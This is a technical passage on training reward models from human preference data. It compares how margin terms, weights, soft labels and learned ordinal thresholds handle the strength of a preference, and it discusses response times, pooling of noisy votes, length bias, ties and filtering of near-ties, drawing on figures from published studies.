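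Inferring preference strength from response times depends on larger differences producing faster choices. Under the usual symmetric models, random delays unrelated to preference do little damage, but systematic ones are more serious. A bored judge who clicks at once would seem to have a strong preference, and long answers take longer to read whatever the judge thinks of them. The theorems also require the whole distribution of response times for each pair, which most preference datasets lack.

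### Ranking strength within groups

ResponseRank, a training method for reward models, uses only the order of response times, and only within groups of comparisons where the times are likely to be comparable, such as those by one judge. If a slow judge takes 20 seconds over one pair and 40 over another, the method treats the first preference as stronger, without comparing either time with a faster judge's times. The same approach would suit grades, since range-frequency effects also make them hard to compare between people.

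Within each group, the method sorts the comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds an artificial item with a fixed value of zero at the end. It then trains the reward model to make this ranking probable. For two comparisons with reward gaps g₁ and g₂, the probability that the first ranks above the second, and the second above zero, is

e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1) × e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1).

If the gap is 1.0 for the stronger preference and 0.5 for the weaker, the probability is 0.32. Swapping the gaps reduces it to 0.22, so training favours a larger gap for the stronger preference. The zero at the end makes training also favour the correct direction for each preference, because a comparison with a negative gap would rank below it. With one comparison in the group, the formula becomes σ(g), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

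The researchers first tested the method on simulated judges, whose true score differences they knew. Each dataset had 50 training comparisons from five sources that worked at very different speeds. They measured the correlation between the true and estimated sizes of the differences. With ordinary noise, the correlation was 0.53 for Bradley-Terry and 0.68 for ResponseRank. When a standard psychological model of decisions generated both the choices and the times, which made the times noisier, the improvement was smaller, from 0.50 to 0.56.

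When the sources differed in speed, ranking all the response times together lowered the correlations to 0.38 and 0.33, well below those of Bradley-Terry. Without those differences, it worked about as well as ranking within groups under ordinary noise.

They then trained reward models on the human judgments in MultiPref. To imitate an ordinary dataset, they took each pair's winner from one of its four judges, chosen at random. They tried several signals of preference strength and tested the models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that differs from the training data. The scores are averages over 30 runs.

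| Signal of strength | How ResponseRank grouped the comparisons | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | – | 52.6% |
| Random order | – | 47.7% |
| Response time | By judge and length of text | 47.2% |
| Grade ("slight" or "clear") | By judge | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four judges | No grouping | 55.6% |

Response times were no better than a random order and made the reward model clearly worse than using no strength signal. The researchers used agreement as a stand-in for true strength, and it had almost no correlation with response time (−0.05 overall and −0.08 within each judge's comparisons). A negative correlation means that faster choices go with stronger agreement. Response time correlated more strongly with text length (0.47). MultiPref's timer also ran while judges answered further questions and justified their choices, so it measured much more than the decision.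 A dataset with a simple choice and a timer that covers only that choice could give a better result, but this one does not support using response times that developers already have.

Grades did better than response times, but their gain of 0.6 percentage points over Bradley-Terry could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The test limited what grades could add because it used only two. The method could rank a comparison only against one to which the same judge had given the other grade, and a third of the comparisons had no such partner. On held-out MultiPref pairs, grades raised accuracy from 70.9 to 73.9 per cent, but stopping the Bradley-Terry training after two passes instead of three raised it to 74.2 per cent.

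Agreement gave the only clear improvement on RewardBench 2. It matched the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30 per cent fewer pairs, but measuring agreement takes four judgments per pair, so it required about 2.8 times as many human judgments in total. The ranking method also mattered. Using the same agreement values as target probabilities in the Bradley-Terry loss raised the score by only 0.5 points, which again could be chance.

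These scores measure how well the reward models pick winners. Nobody knows the true score differences in MultiPref, so the experiment cannot show which signal recovers them best. Agreement also mixes votes with grades. It is the average of the four judges' votes, with a clear preference counted as 1, a slight one as 0.5, and votes for the other answer as negative. Four clear votes for A give an agreement of 1, and four slight ones give 0.5. Two clear votes for each answer give 0, the same as four ties, so agreement does not distinguish a pair that sharply divides people from one that nobody can tell apart.

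## What do training losses do with the strength of a preference?

A developer who has collected graded preferences must decide how a grade such as "much better" should change the loss. She can subtract a margin term from the reward gap, give the label more weight, replace the binary label with a probability, or learn the boundaries between grades on the reward scale during training. The choice matters most when labels conflict. With the same ten votes, these methods can produce reward gaps from 0.36 to 2.32.

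### Subtracting a margin term

Meta used a margin term in 2023 to train the reward models for its Llama 2 chatbots. The loss is

loss = −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser − m),

where m depends on the grade. In the larger of the two versions that Meta tried, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or "unsure".

On a single label, the margin term makes the loss push the gap up more strongly, and the push stays strong at larger gaps. At a gap of 3, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.05 under the ordinary loss and 0.50 with a margin term of 3. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, with or without a margin term, so the 3 is not a target.

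Conflicting labels do lead to a definite gap. Suppose 60 judges call answer A significantly better and 40 call answer B significantly better, so each label has a margin term of 3 in its own direction. At a gap of 0.41, where the ordinary loss settles, the votes for A now push with a total force of 56 and the votes for B with 39. The gap therefore keeps growing until

60 σ(3 − gap) = 40 σ(3 + gap).

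The solution is 2.32, which the ordinary loss would reach only at a choice rate of 91 per cent. With τ at 0.1, as in the earlier training example, a chatbot that was equally likely to write either answer before training would end up about 12 billion times as likely to write A as the other answer, instead of 58 times.

The table shows the same calculation for other choice rates, again with a margin term of 3 on every label.

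| Choice rate | Gap without margin term | Gap with margin term | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 9.7 times |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.32 | 5.7 times |
| 75% | 1.10 | 3.70 | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5.08 | 2.3 times |

The margin term enlarges the differences most for the closest pairs, so it also changes the proportions between them. The 90 per cent difference is 5.4 times the 60 per cent difference without the term and only 2.2 times with it. Meta reduced this effect by giving near-ties a margin term of zero. That does not help when a pair divides people sharply, because people on both sides then give high grades.

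*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects that this loss is not based on any model of how people assign grades. The objection is correct when m varies with the grade: for two equal answers, Meta's four margins imply probabilities for the eight possible labels that add up to 187 per cent. If m is the same for every label, however, the loss matches the Rao-Kupper model, in which m is the threshold below which a judge declares a tie, and σ(gap − m) and σ(−gap − m) are the probabilities that A wins and that B wins. With a threshold of 3, judges would declare a tie for about 90 per cent of pairs of equal answers. The training data contain no ties, so the model can fit them only if the two answers' scores are far apart.

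### Weighting the label

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the number outside the logarithm:

loss = −w ln σ(r_winner − r_loser),

with a weight w of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They point out that this resembles showing the model the stronger pairs more often. In effect, a judge who says "much better" casts three votes.

If six judges call A much better and four call B slightly better, the weighted vote is 18 to 4, and the gap settles at ln(18/4), or 1.50, instead of 0.41. If all ten judges use the same grade, the weights cancel and the gap stays at 0.41, whether the grade is "slightly better" or "much better". A weight therefore determines how much a label counts against conflicting labels and how much the pair influences the network's shared parameters, but it doesn't represent the size of the difference.

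Weighting can also overturn a majority. If six judges find A slightly better and four find B much better, B wins by 12 to 6 and the gap is −0.69. This would be right for the divided crowd described earlier, whose minority felt more strongly. But the weighting assumes that "much better" is three times as strong a preference as "slightly better" and means the same to every judge.

### Replacing the winner with a probability

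Soft labels state how confident the model should be. If q is the probability attached to the grade, then

loss = −q ln σ(r_winner − r_loser) − (1 − q) ln σ(r_loser − r_winner).

Afsharrad and colleagues give example soft labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades of preference, from strongest to weakest. Unlike a margin term or a weight, a soft label sets a target for the gap even when a pair has only one judgment. The loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, for a label of 0.95, and at a gap of 0.62 for a label of 0.65. If the gap exceeds its target, minimizing the loss reduces it.

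The implied judge is estimating a choice rate, so the loss treats her label of "significantly better" as an estimate that 95 per cent of people would agree. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) makes a weaker assumption, called "wisdom of the crowd". It treats each annotator as a random draw from the population and requires only that the labels average to the population's choice rate. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A, and the scale is 1 for "better", 0.5 for "same" and 0 for "worse". Labels of 1 from 35 per cent of judges, 0.5 from 50 per cent and 0 from 15 per cent would satisfy the assumption, because they average 0.60.

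Probabilities that a developer assigns by hand can easily fail to match judges' choice rates. If 60 judges find A negligibly better and 40 find B negligibly better, assigning 0.65 to each judge's preferred option gives A an average label of 0.53 instead of 0.60, and the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.12. The same uncertainty enters the loss twice, through the split vote and through the cautious labels. A developer could check for this by collecting plain votes on some pairs and comparing the choice rates with the average soft labels.

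### Learning the borders between grades

Afsharrad and colleagues start from a model of the judge and derive the loss from it. The judge feels a difference equal to the reward gap plus logistic noise, and reports the grade whose range contains that feeling. If a grade covers the range from a lower border ζ₁ to an upper border ζ₂, its probability is

P(grade) = σ(ζ₂ − gap) − σ(ζ₁ − gap).

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Training adjusts the borders along with the network's weights, so nobody has to decide in advance how far apart "slightly better" and "much better" are. Statisticians call this method ordinal regression. With a single pair of borders, one on each side of a tie, it is the Rao-Kupper model.

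Suppose "slightly better" covers felt differences from 0 to 2 and "much better" covers everything above 2. A single "slightly better" label then fits best at a gap of 1, the middle of its range. The "much better" range has no upper limit, so the label's probability is σ(gap − 2), and its loss is the same as with a margin term of 2. The method therefore keeps the margin term for the highest grade, but estimates its value from the data.

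The next table applies every loss to ten votes, six for A and four for B. The margin terms and weights are 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", and the corresponding soft labels are 0.75 and 0.95. The border stays at 2.

| Grades | Plain | Margin term | Weights | Soft labels | Ordered thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "slightly better" | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| All "much better" | 0.41 | 2.32 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 1.40 |
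| A "much better", B "slightly better" | 0.41 | 2.40 | 1.50 | 0.71 | 1.78 |
| A "slightly better", B "much better" | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.69 | −0.12 | −0.50 |

With ordered thresholds, the gap for ten "much better" votes is more than six times the gap for ten "slightly better" votes, although both split 60 to 40. The ratio is about three with the margin term and less than two with soft labels, and the two gaps are equal with weights. In the last row, three of the methods put the minority's answer ahead because the minority's preference is stronger, but the majority's answer stays ahead with this choice of margin terms.

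The second row also shows a limit of the ordered model. At a gap of 1.40, it predicts that only 3 per cent of judges would call B much better, but 40 per cent did. One noisy scale cannot describe two opposed camps, so the fitted gap falls somewhere between them.

Learned borders can again leave rewards without a fixed unit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training pair in the range of its grade, multiplying all rewards and borders by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, so there is no best solution and the numbers grow without limit. In Thurstone's terms, the judges' noise supplies the unit, and a network that fits every label perfectly leaves no noise to supply it. The researchers therefore add a penalty on the squares of the borders, which keeps training stable but makes the size of the reward gaps depend partly on the developer's choice of penalty.

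Direct preference optimisation can use all of these losses with its own reward, which is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training changes an answer's probability. With β at 0.1, reaching a reward gap equal to a margin term of 3 means multiplying the odds of the better answer over the worse one by e³⁰, or about ten trillion. This is less extreme than it sounds for long answers, whose probabilities are products of hundreds of token probabilities. The same margin term corresponds to a larger change in the odds when β is smaller.

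### What the margin term did for Llama 2

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and graded their preference on the four-point scale. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in total. The final reward model for helpfulness picked the annotator's choice in 80.7 per cent of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5 per cent of "better" pairs, 60.9 per cent of "slightly better" pairs and 54.7 per cent of near-ties.

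Grades therefore track something a reward model can learn to predict. If the model had always picked the majority's favourite, these accuracies would be choice rates, and the logistic curve would convert them into score differences of 1.43, 0.73, 0.44 and 0.19. Each difference would be roughly twice the one for the grade below, whereas Meta's margin terms rise in equal steps. The true differences are probably larger, because the reward model must have picked the wrong favourite for some pairs. The comparison still suggests that Meta's margin terms of 3, 2, 1 and 0 were guesses about the spacing.

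Meta measured the effect of the margin term by training the helpfulness model without it, with the values above, and with values a third as large. The table shows the percentage accuracy for each grade.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin term | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margin term | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
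| Large margin term | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The average gain is at most half a point. It is largest for the clearest pairs, which the model already handled best, and the larger margin term slightly reduced accuracy on near-ties. The differences on near-ties are too small to prove much, but they are in the direction one would expect if the loss mainly widens gaps that are already wide.

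The margin term had a more visible effect on the rewards themselves. It pushed them towards the extremes and into two separate clusters, and the larger margin term made the split more pronounced. An accuracy score would not show this change, but Meta warned that it could matter in the last step of training, because the algorithms used there can be sensitive to a change in the distribution of rewards.

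Llama 2 also offers some evidence about how judges use grades. As Meta's chatbots improved, the two answers in each pair became more alike, and the share of near-ties grew sharply from batch to batch while the share of "significantly better" fell. Under Parducci's theory, the mix of grades should have stayed about the same, so the grades evidently kept some fixed meaning. The evidence is indirect, because Meta also hired more annotators and moved to harder prompts over the same period.

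Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) found a gain of similar size in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*. They had GPT-4 grade existing human comparisons and used the grades as margin terms. Accuracy on the human test set rose from 60.8 to 61.7 per cent. They also proposed a version without grades, which uses the average reward gap in each training batch as the margin term for every pair whose gap is below that average. This version treats a small gap as an error, even though a small gap is correct for a near-tie.

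Meta removed the margin term from the loss when it trained Llama 3 in 2024, because the term helped less as the amount of data grew. It still used the grades of preference strength, but only to choose which pairs to train on.

### Weights against margin terms

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues compared the losses directly by training the same 70-billion-parameter language model on the same 6,766 pairs with each loss. They did this twice, starting once from the language model itself and once from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The second starting model scored 93.0 on RewardBench before it was trained on any preference pairs.

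| Loss | RewardBench, starting from the language model | RewardBench, starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin term | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weights | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Only the weighted loss improved on the ratings model it started from. It beat the plain loss by 1.2 points in the first version and 1.0 in the second, which only slightly favours weighting. Chance alone gives a single RewardBench score an error of roughly half a point, and for each loss the researchers reported whichever of several saved versions of the model had the highest RewardBench score.

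Their explanation compares the losses on a "much better" pair. When the model already favors the right winner by a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. When it favors the wrong winner by 3, the margin loss is 6.00 and the weighted loss is 9.15. The weighted loss therefore puts more of its penalty on mistakes. They also suggest that a high margin loss on a correct prediction could push the model away from that prediction. The pair itself cannot cause this, because the margin loss still pushes the pair's gap in the right direction. Any harm would have to come through the model's shared weights, if updates from an already correct pair made predictions on other pairs worse.

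Wang and colleagues add that weighting should make training less sensitive to labelling errors, because annotators make more errors when the preference is slight. The small repeat study described earlier is consistent with this. But the researchers had already removed much of the noise from this dataset. They applied the same filter as for HelpSteer3 and left out the 22 per cent of pairs whose average rounded to zero, which raised weighted kappa from 0.49 to 0.88. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, where the losses differ most.

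It also shows that subtracting two ratings is a poor way to obtain a grade. When annotators gave both answers the same helpfulness rating, they still consistently preferred one in 45.5 per cent of cases. Training with the weighted loss gave 92.9 using differences between ratings and 93.7 using the grades that annotators gave while comparing the answers.

The choice of loss mattered even less for direct preference optimisation. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, where a language model compares a chatbot's answers with a reference model's, the plain version scored 52.8, the margin version 52.6 and the weighted version 52.9, each with an uncertainty of almost 3 points. The versions were also close on two other benchmarks, and none led on all three.

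### Do learned thresholds work better?

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which gave 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Ordered thresholds with symmetric borders, in which "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" cover equally wide ranges, had the highest average score in 7 of them. The weighted loss did so in 2, and the margin term, soft labels and another version of the thresholds in 1 each.

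Across all 12 combinations, the symmetric version averaged 71.1 per cent, the weighted loss 69.4, the margin term 69.1 and soft labels 66.8. In individual combinations, the symmetric version ranged from 4.1 points ahead of the best older loss to 3.9 points behind. A version with asymmetric borders, which add only three adjustable numbers to a network with billions, averaged 67.6. The researchers take this as a sign that people's preferences are symmetric. But asymmetric borders can take any values that symmetric ones can, so the 3.5-point drop looks more like unstable training or chance. Each score comes from one run with one random seed, and with this much variation, the symmetric version's 1.7-point lead over the weighted loss is weak evidence that it is better.

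Unlike the older losses, the method tries to predict the grade itself. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, its prediction was exactly right for 29.7 per cent and within one step on the seven-point scale for 72.5 per cent. The figures were higher on HelpSteer3 validation data, at about 55 and 85 per cent, but the datasets differ, and HelpSteer3's annotators may simply have been more predictable.

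In Wang and colleagues' figures for HelpSteer2, 22 per cent of pairs averaged out to a tie and another 33 per cent to a slight preference one way or the other. As a baseline, always predicting a tie would therefore be exactly right about 22 per cent of the time and within one step about 55 per cent of the time. The learned thresholds do better, though their exact accuracy of 29.7 per cent is not far above 22 per cent.

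Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted borders to reward models they had already trained with the older losses. The best exact accuracy was 16.1 per cent, and the best accuracy within one step was 48.7 per cent. They conclude that the borders and rewards have to be learned together. But both figures are lower than those from always predicting a tie, which well-placed borders could have matched by making the range for ties very wide. The older models may have overfitted, since each went through the data five times and Wang and colleagues saw overfitting with such losses after a single pass.

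The new loss also appears to make mistakes less severe. On RewardBench, a plain Bradley-Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, and the wrong answer led by 3.83 on average. The model with ordered thresholds ranked 282 pairs wrongly, with an average lead of 0.50. Unlike the number of mistakes, the average lead depends on the scale of the rewards, which the penalty on the borders holds down. Dividing all of the plain model's rewards by eight would shrink its average lead about as much without changing any predictions. A fair comparison would divide each model's average lead in wrong pairs by its average lead in correct ones.

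### How exact does a grade have to be?

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tests how much the exact grade matters by randomly moving training grades one step up or down the seven-point scale, so that "A slightly better" becomes either "A better" or a tie. This cannot reverse a preference, although it gives an original tie a random winner. Another version of the experiment replaces grades with random ones, which often reverses the preference. The table gives the average RewardBench score in per cent for comparison with the 84.3 obtained with the original grades.

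| Share of grades changed | Moved one step | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

The model picked winners as well as before even when every grade was off by one step. But when half the grades were replaced with random ones, about a fifth of the preferences were reversed, and the score fell by almost 9 points.

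Averaging explains the first result better than Afsharrad and colleagues' explanation, which is that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases. The experiment had no systematic bias to absorb, because the changes went up and down equally often. A grade of 2 becomes 1 half the time and 3 half the time, so over thousands of similar pairs its average is still 2. Only the ends of the scale are distorted, where a grade of 3 falls to an average of 2.5.

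On clean validation pairs, the model predicted grades about as accurately after training on shifted grades as after training on the originals, so it had still learned which preferences were strong. The experiment therefore shows that no single grade has to be exact, not that the strength of a preference is useless. A developer who mainly wants a reward model that picks the right winner should worry more about reversed preferences than about whether annotators can tell "slightly better" from "better".

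Human errors may not fully cancel out. If annotators consistently grade long answers one step too high, averaging preserves the error, and the model learns to overvalue length. Averaging also preserves the error if one company's annotators use "much better" more freely than another's and the two companies work on different subjects. Because the learned borders are the same for every annotator, they can correct a habit that all annotators share but not differences between them.

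### Giving each answer a distribution of scores

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* applies ordered categories to each answer instead of to the comparison. Its reward model gives an answer a probability for each score from 1 to 9, using the language model's next-token probabilities for those digits. The probability that answer A beats answer B is the probability that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. With continuous scores and Gumbel noise, the same method gives the Bradley-Terry model.

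Comparisons alone don't determine the resulting scores, even though their fixed range of 1 to 9 makes them look easier to interpret than ordinary rewards. Suppose answer A always scores 5, while answer B scores 4 with a probability of 60 per cent and 6 otherwise. A wins 60 per cent of the time, and its average is 0.2 higher. If B's better score is 9 instead of 6, A still wins 60 per cent of the time, but B's average is now 1 point higher. The loss is the same in both cases, so the method, which uses the average as the reward, could rank either answer first.

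The paper addresses this by also having annotators label each answer bad, normal or good. Training then moves the answer's probability towards scores of 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9, respectively. These labels serve the same purpose as the anchors in the Gaussian reward models described earlier.

The results suggest that the labels help more than the distributions. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,000 role-playing examples with quality labels, then measured how well it picked good answers and avoided bad ones. The table gives the overall percentage scores for training with and without an equal amount of general data that had no quality labels.

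| Method | Role-play data only | With general data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Weighted Bradley-Terry | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Score distributions | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Score distributions with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The paper calls the weighted version a "margin" method, but the method multiplies the loss by 10, 3 or 1. Before quality labels were added to the training, it came within 0.2 points of training on score distributions on both datasets, so a simple weight captured nearly all of the benefit. On general benchmarks, adding the labels improved all four model sizes on the two PPE benchmarks but lowered every score on RewardBench. The researchers blame the labels in the general data, which an AI system assigned and people only roughly corrected. For role-play, where annotators had labelled the answers more carefully, the labels improved every measure.

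## Can a model be aligned to differences smaller than the noise?

Suppose a small improvement, such as a clearer opening sentence, adds 0.1 to an answer's score on the logistic scale. Judges then prefer the improved answer only 52.5 per cent of the time, and it would take about 3,100 judgments to establish which of the two answers people prefer. Most training pairs have one judgment, which is too few to show reliably which answer is preferred when the difference is this small.

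But a reward model doesn't have to learn the distinction from one pair. If 10,000 pairs differ in how clear the opening is, and each has a single judgment, the standard error of the estimated effect is

1 / √(10,000 × 0.525 × 0.475) ≈ 0.02.

The estimate will usually fall between 0.06 and 0.14, even though nearly half the labels favour the wrong answer. This is the best case, because the pairs differ in nothing else. If other differences split the labels 90 to 10 on every pair, the standard error would rise to about 0.03, provided the model accounts for those differences correctly.

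Pooling also works with human judges. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had a language model answer 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, then asked practising lawyers to compare the answers. The lawyers chose the answer intended to be better in 66.9 per cent of single comparisons. When the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to combine the roughly 50 votes on each task, the resulting order of the three levels had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order.

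Pooling needs more or less data depending on the size of the differences and how well the comparisons connect the answers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, derive an accuracy bound from these two quantities. In a simulation with 16 items, they spaced the scores evenly without changing their order, which widened the smallest differences. This raised accuracy substantially when there were few comparisons, especially on the closest pairs. The gain shrank with more comparisons because the model could then learn the smaller differences too.

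They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several real datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. SHP produced smaller average reward gaps than HH-RLHF, 8.8 against 10.8, but its comparisons were better connected to the test answers. The model trained on SHP was 78.4 per cent accurate, compared with 74.0 for HH-RLHF. Pairs that cover the right differences may therefore be more useful to a developer than pairs with obvious winners.

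### When pooling fails

Pooling fails for rare features. If only 50 training pairs differ in whether the answer mentions a certain drug interaction, the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.28, almost three times as large as a true effect of 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 1,600 such pairs, no matter how many other pairs the dataset contains.

The model must also be able to represent the feature. If a small model cannot distinguish a valid proof from one with a subtle gap, training on thousands of such pairs can teach it only about other differences between the proofs, such as their length.

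Opposite tastes are a third obstacle. In the earlier example, the 55 per cent choice rate came from two groups whose strong preferences nearly cancelled out. A reward model trained on such votes learns a tiny effect that describes neither group, and more data only makes the estimate of that effect more precise.

### More votes do not remove a bias

If judges share a bias, collecting more judgments can make the wrong conclusion more likely, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. Suppose one answer is better by 0.1, but judges favour the longer answer by 0.3. If the better answer is the shorter one, its net advantage is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and it wins only 45 per cent of the time. It would get a majority in about 13 per cent of polls of 100 judges, but in less than 0.1 per cent of polls of 1,000.

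The same preference for longer answers hardly affects a clear pair. If the better answer leads by 2.2, the bias reduces how often raters choose it only from 90 to 87 per cent.

Yang and colleagues measured an effect of this kind. In their original comparisons, the answer meant to be better was longer 99.3 per cent of the time. So they kept each "excellent" answer, generated a new, longer version of the weaker one, and asked the same lawyers to judge again. They collected 300 judgments from 12 lawyers.

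| Excellent answer compared with | Wins when longer | Wins when shorter | Part linked to length | Remaining part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 64.2% | 45.0% | 9.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Intermediate answer | 74.4% | 42.8% | 15.8 points | 8.6 points |

The last two columns depend on the assumption that length helps the longer answer as much as it hurts the shorter one. On the logistic scale, the closer pairs have a length effect of about 0.39 and a remaining difference of 0.19, close to the values in the invented example.

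The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 34 points for the drop in the win rate among the closer pairs. Yang and colleagues also warn that longer answers may contain more useful analysis, and that rewriting may have changed the answers' quality in other ways. Part of the length effect could therefore reflect sound judgments about substance.

Evidence from medicine suggests that longer answers can win votes without being better in substance. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers in clinical comparisons were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with ratings of safety-critical qualities.

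AI judges often share the bias. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every AI judge tested favoured the longer answer in pairs of spoken chatbot answers that people had rated as ties. This had little effect on the ranking of systems, because ties were about 20 per cent of the data and no system benefited much more than the others. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), however, Claude tended to prefer the original answers to versions that the researchers had lengthened, mostly with filler.

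Even when a reward model can estimate the effects of length and quality separately, it cannot determine from the votes whether the preference for longer responses is a mistake or something people really want, so the developer has to decide.

### Using ties to correct a bias

If a developer decides that a feature should not matter, ties can help remove its influence. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if it predicts the winner in the training data without making an answer better. Adding more pairs of the same kind does not reduce a model's reliance on such a feature, because the new pairs contain the same pattern. To reduce that reliance, the developer adds pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious feature and picks each winner at random.

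If the model has a reward gap of m on such a tie, the average loss over the two possible labels is

−½ [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)].

This loss is lowest when the gap m is zero, and its gradient, ½ tanh(m/2), pushes the gap towards zero. The gradient is 0.07 at a gap of 0.3 and 0.45 at a gap of 3, so training on a tie has almost no effect if the model's gap is already near zero. Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties on which a model trained without them has the largest gaps.

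In one experiment, a language model with 1 billion parameters learned to recommend hotels. Price, distance, star rating and a fixed random term determined which hotel was better. Seven irrelevant fields, such as the age of the building, also predicted the winner in training, but the researchers reversed that correlation in the test. Trained with 500 selected ties, the model was right 92.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent with 500 random ones. In a second task, where the spurious feature was the number of emojis, the figures were 68.4 and 59.3 per cent. The researchers built these ties by changing only what they knew to be irrelevant, whereas two real answers that split the vote evenly may still differ in ways that matter.

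*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that labelling ties at random also weakens a bias without removing it. In a simplified dataset where pairs differ only in length and judges favour the longer answer by 0.3, adding an equal number of randomly labelled ties lowers the learned effect to 0.15. The paper's method instead labels every added tie in favour of the style that tends to lose in the other pairs, and weights these ties so that the average style difference is zero at the start of training.

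### Should developers drop near-ties?

A more common response to noisy labels is to leave out the closest pairs. There is some theory behind it. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume that the best answer rarely wins by a narrow choice rate. For any t below one half, the share of prompts on which it beats a rival at a rate of at most ½ + t must be no more than

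c t^(α/(1−α)),

where c is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α means clearer preferences. They then bound the regret, which is the average score lost by choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward instead of the best one. The bound is proportional to

(squared error of the rewards)^(1/(3−2α)).

Without the assumption, the exponent is 1/3, so halving the bound requires cutting the squared error to an eighth. When α is 0.5, cutting it to a quarter is enough, and as α approaches 1, halving it is nearly enough. The result holds for both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models.

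This shows that clear preferences are easier to learn from, but not that deleting near-ties from the training data makes the remaining problem easy. Users will still ask questions whose best answers are close. A wrong choice between two close answers also adds little regret, which is reasonable only if the score reflects what matters.

Experiments on dropping pairs often use "margin" to mean a model's reward gap, not a grade from a person. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) first trained a reward model on all their pairs from HH-RLHF. They ranked the pairs by that model's reward gap, trained a new reward model on those with the largest gaps, and used the new model to train a chatbot. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answers to those people had chosen in the dataset.

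| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share with largest gaps kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The gains over using all pairs are large, but the table shows the best of several subset sizes for each method. A random subset of about half the data also beat the full data by 4.5 points on Mistral, so these results can vary by several points for reasons unrelated to the gaps. Keeping too few pairs lowered the win rate, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

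The filtered reward models picked the winning answer on the test set about as often as the unfiltered ones, but they were more confident, as their reward gaps implied a higher average choice rate. The filter therefore seems to have improved the chatbots by widening the reward gaps, without making the reward models more accurate.

Lin and colleagues showed that small gaps tend to indicate uncertain pairs. GPT-4 judged 512 pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, it gave the same verdict all 12 times for more than half and agreed with 83 per cent of the human labels. Its verdicts on pairs with the smallest gaps were less consistent and matched the labels less than half the time. Their theoretical argument for dropping such pairs is weaker. It is based on how far the loss from one label differs from the loss with every judge's vote, but these errors average out over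 many pairs if labels are random draws from the judges.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, found that two ways of measuring the gap between a pair's answers can lead to opposite choices about which pairs to use. Earlier studies had found that training benefits from pairs with a large gap in the scores given by a separate reward model, and from pairs with a small gap implied by the language model's own probabilities for the two answers. Many pairs meet only one of these criteria, because both gaps are large or both are small.

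They combine the two by subtracting the size of the language model's gap from the size of the reward model's. A high result marks a pair on which the reward model's scores differ widely and the language model has not yet learned that difference. For two language models, training on the top 40 per cent of pairs by this measure beat training on a random 40 per cent by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard.

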